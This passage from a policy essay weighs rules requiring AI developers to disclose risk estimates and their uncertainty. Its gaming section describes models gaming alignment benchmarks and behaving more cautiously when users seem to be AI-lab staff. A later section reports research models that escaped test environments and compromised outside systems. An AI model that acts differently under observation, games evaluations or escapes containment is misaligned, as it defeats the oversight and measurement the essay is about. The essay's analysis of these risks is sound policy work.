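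### An unequal burden on methods with bounds

A disclosure rule could penalize the developers who know most about their own systems. Suppose one company calibrates its system with conformal prediction and promises a failure rate of 12%. It also publishes a ceiling of 41.5% under distribution shift, like the ceiling Fayyazi and colleagues estimated for graduate science questions. Its competitor runs an ordinary benchmark, reports a 12% error rate, and has no bound to disclose. A hurried buyer would prefer the competitor, and the first company might stop using the method that produced the bound.

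This is a serious objection to a rule that covers only the mismatch terms a developer has already calculated. A better rule would require every developer to fill in the same list of terms, such as sampling error, distribution shift, elicitation and harms that the labels miss. The competitor would then have to write "unquantified" next to distribution shift, and a careful buyer would see that it had no upper bound on the true risk.

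Hurried buyers might still be misled, so developers may need to face a consequence for leaving the line empty. Bank supervisors can require extra capital for risks that a bank can't model. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development altogether. They also believe that developers currently can't justify many of the assumptions, so their rule would probably stop most work on advanced models if it applied today. A government that wants disclosure without a moratorium could choose a milder consequence, such as more frequent outside testing.

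### Gaming

Companies and models may both learn to do well on whatever a regulator asks for. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the tests come from the same commercial environment as the products, so competitive pressure shapes both. Once companies know what evaluators look for, a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Cotra makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game an alignment benchmark.

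Developers could game mismatch terms as well. In the sample entry, the company could understate its mismatch by leaving an unusually bad month out of its audits or choosing auditors who recognise few threats. It could also overstate the mismatch, claiming 30 points so that no audit would find a larger one. Canadian banks overstated their risk in much the same way.

Gaming is therefore a stronger reason to keep some test material secret and fix the method in advance than to keep the results secret. If a company trains its filter on the test messages, the measured miss rate falls but the rate in live chat doesn't, so the gap between them grows. Someone who saw only the test score would think the filter had improved, and would need the audits to notice the problem. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* recommends a similar compromise, in which companies are open about how they evaluate their systems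 without releasing sensitive models.

This defence is weaker when the model adapts to observers. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, although the effects were small on average. Audits of ordinary use would avoid some of this bias, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that they don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

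### Help for attackers and competitors

Details about a safeguard's weaknesses can help people get around it. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls companies use to prevent misuse. Barnett and Thiergart's publication rule exempts anything that would alert malicious actors to new threats.

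The size of a gap is usually less useful to an attacker than its cause. The sample entry shows that up to 6% of threats may get through, but anyone could find that out by sending a few hundred messages. A list of the code words that the filter misses would help an attacker far more, and readers don't need one to choose between filters. Certificates for individual inputs are an exception because, as Cullen and colleagues argued, the number itself can shorten an attacker's search. For dangerous abilities in biology, even a vague description of what the testers failed to cover might reveal too much, so the developer could show the line to a regulator and publish only its status.

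Developers may also want secrecy to protect information from competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This can be a safety reason, because rivals who copied a more efficient training method might build dangerous systems sooner. It can also be a commercial reason, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which applied. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. An evaluator can report whether the company kept to this if the evaluator's contract allows it to describe the redactions.

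### Legal exposure

A company that publishes a ceiling of 6% has put in writing that it knew its filter might miss that many threats. If a player later carried out a threat the filter missed, the victim's lawyers could use the entry as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that never measured the gap would have no such document. The safest legal strategy might therefore be to measure nothing and write "unquantified" on every line.

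This argument and the replies to it are inferences, and the outcome would vary between legal systems. One reply is that withholding the expected gap also carries legal risks, because courts can often order companies to hand over internal documents. A company that advertised a 2% miss rate while privately expecting 6% would be in a worse position than one that had published both figures. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives developers some reason to state their doubts.

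A legislature could also stop courts from treating a developer's honest, published estimate of the mismatch term as proof of fault, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. NTIA reports that some commenters proposed a similar safe harbour, or protection from legal liability, for outside researchers who study AI risks. Without such protection for developers, or a duty to measure common failures, the objection is strong, because a rule that covers only known gaps would reward companies for not looking for gaps.

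### Whether outsiders can check the inputs

A published figure is only as reliable as the data behind it. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered it or checked what had happened.

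Open publication therefore can't replace auditors. Readers of the sample entry can check the arithmetic, but they have to trust the company about the 19 audits. An auditor could quickly test the claim for a common failure. Suppose the auditor collects 400 recent threats at random and finds that the filter missed 40 of them. If the true miss rate were 6%, 40 or more misses would occur only about once in 1,000 such checks. The auditor would need access to live messages, but not to the model's internal workings or training data.

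Rare or hidden failures take far more work to check, and few people are available to do it. Fathom's briefing cites Miles Brundage's estimate that the US body overseeing financial auditors employs about 800 people, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance. If the rule covered every product, most entries would go unchecked. A regulator could require entries only from large developers, or have auditors choose entries at random so that no company knew in advance which figures the auditors would check.

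Publication still helps where outsiders can't see the inputs, because it commits the developer to a claim. If the filter company publishes in January what would falsify its estimate, it will find it harder to reinterpret a bad audit in June. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, want policymakers to demand evidence for the specific claim a company makes, since companies often test narrow tasks and then make much broader claims. The "assumptions" line in the sample entry shows readers how far the 6% ceiling applies.

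### When developers should disclose

Companies already test models and publish system cards when they release a new model, so that is the obvious time for disclosure. But staff are also busiest then, and if publishing the figures could delay a launch, managers would press safety researchers to finish quickly and the work would suffer.

A rule tied to releases may also apply too late. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and a dangerous model could do harm or be stolen during that time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If a company kept its most capable model for internal use, the rule might never cover it. A demanding rule could even encourage companies to do this to avoid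 the paperwork.

Developers could instead report every quarter. The reports could cover unreleased models that are clearly more capable than anything on sale, with a delay of a few months to protect commercial plans. A report on older models would then serve as evidence about newer ones. This works only if progress is slow enough and the safeguards have some margin, for instance if they would suffice for any model the company is likely to build in the next six months. If AI research speeds up, the reports have to become more frequent. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk from the most advanced systems even over months.

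Another reason to separate the disclosure of mismatch terms from release is that developers can't compare a forecast with real use until people have used the model. It therefore seems sensible for the developer to file its forecast and assumptions with a regulator or auditor before release, then publish the forecast alongside the observed rate in the next quarterly report. If OpenAI had filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts this way, readers could have been sure that the method didn't change once the model was in use.

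Some findings should be published only after a delay, for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies ask for the same when researchers find security flaws, and the request is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end. Otherwise, the company could postpone an embarrassing result until it solved the problem, however long that took.

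### The facts on which the positions turn

Open publication is worthwhile only if readers can use the evidence to correct a company's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as very low. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with this conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An expert reader could see that the published argument was too weak, but needed more than the report to find out whether the conclusion was right. Ordinary buyers and voters might not have noticed the weakness. A trial comparing people's decisions with and without a disclosure entry would show whether the entry helps them.

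The case for confidential disclosure depends on how much of the important evidence is dangerous to publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, but the report was about the speed of AI research, where commercial secrets are unusually valuable. The miss rate of a content filter is much less sensitive. If most mismatch terms are more like that miss rate, developers could publish them without much harm. The case also depends on whether embedded auditors stay independent, and the pilots at OpenAI are too recent to be evidence either way.

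For people who would wait to require publication, the main question is whether developers can produce estimates that prove accurate in later use. They probably can for frequent failures that are visible in a conversation, although OpenAI's forecasts included one very large error. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic harm, so developers required by law to publish a number would have to guess.
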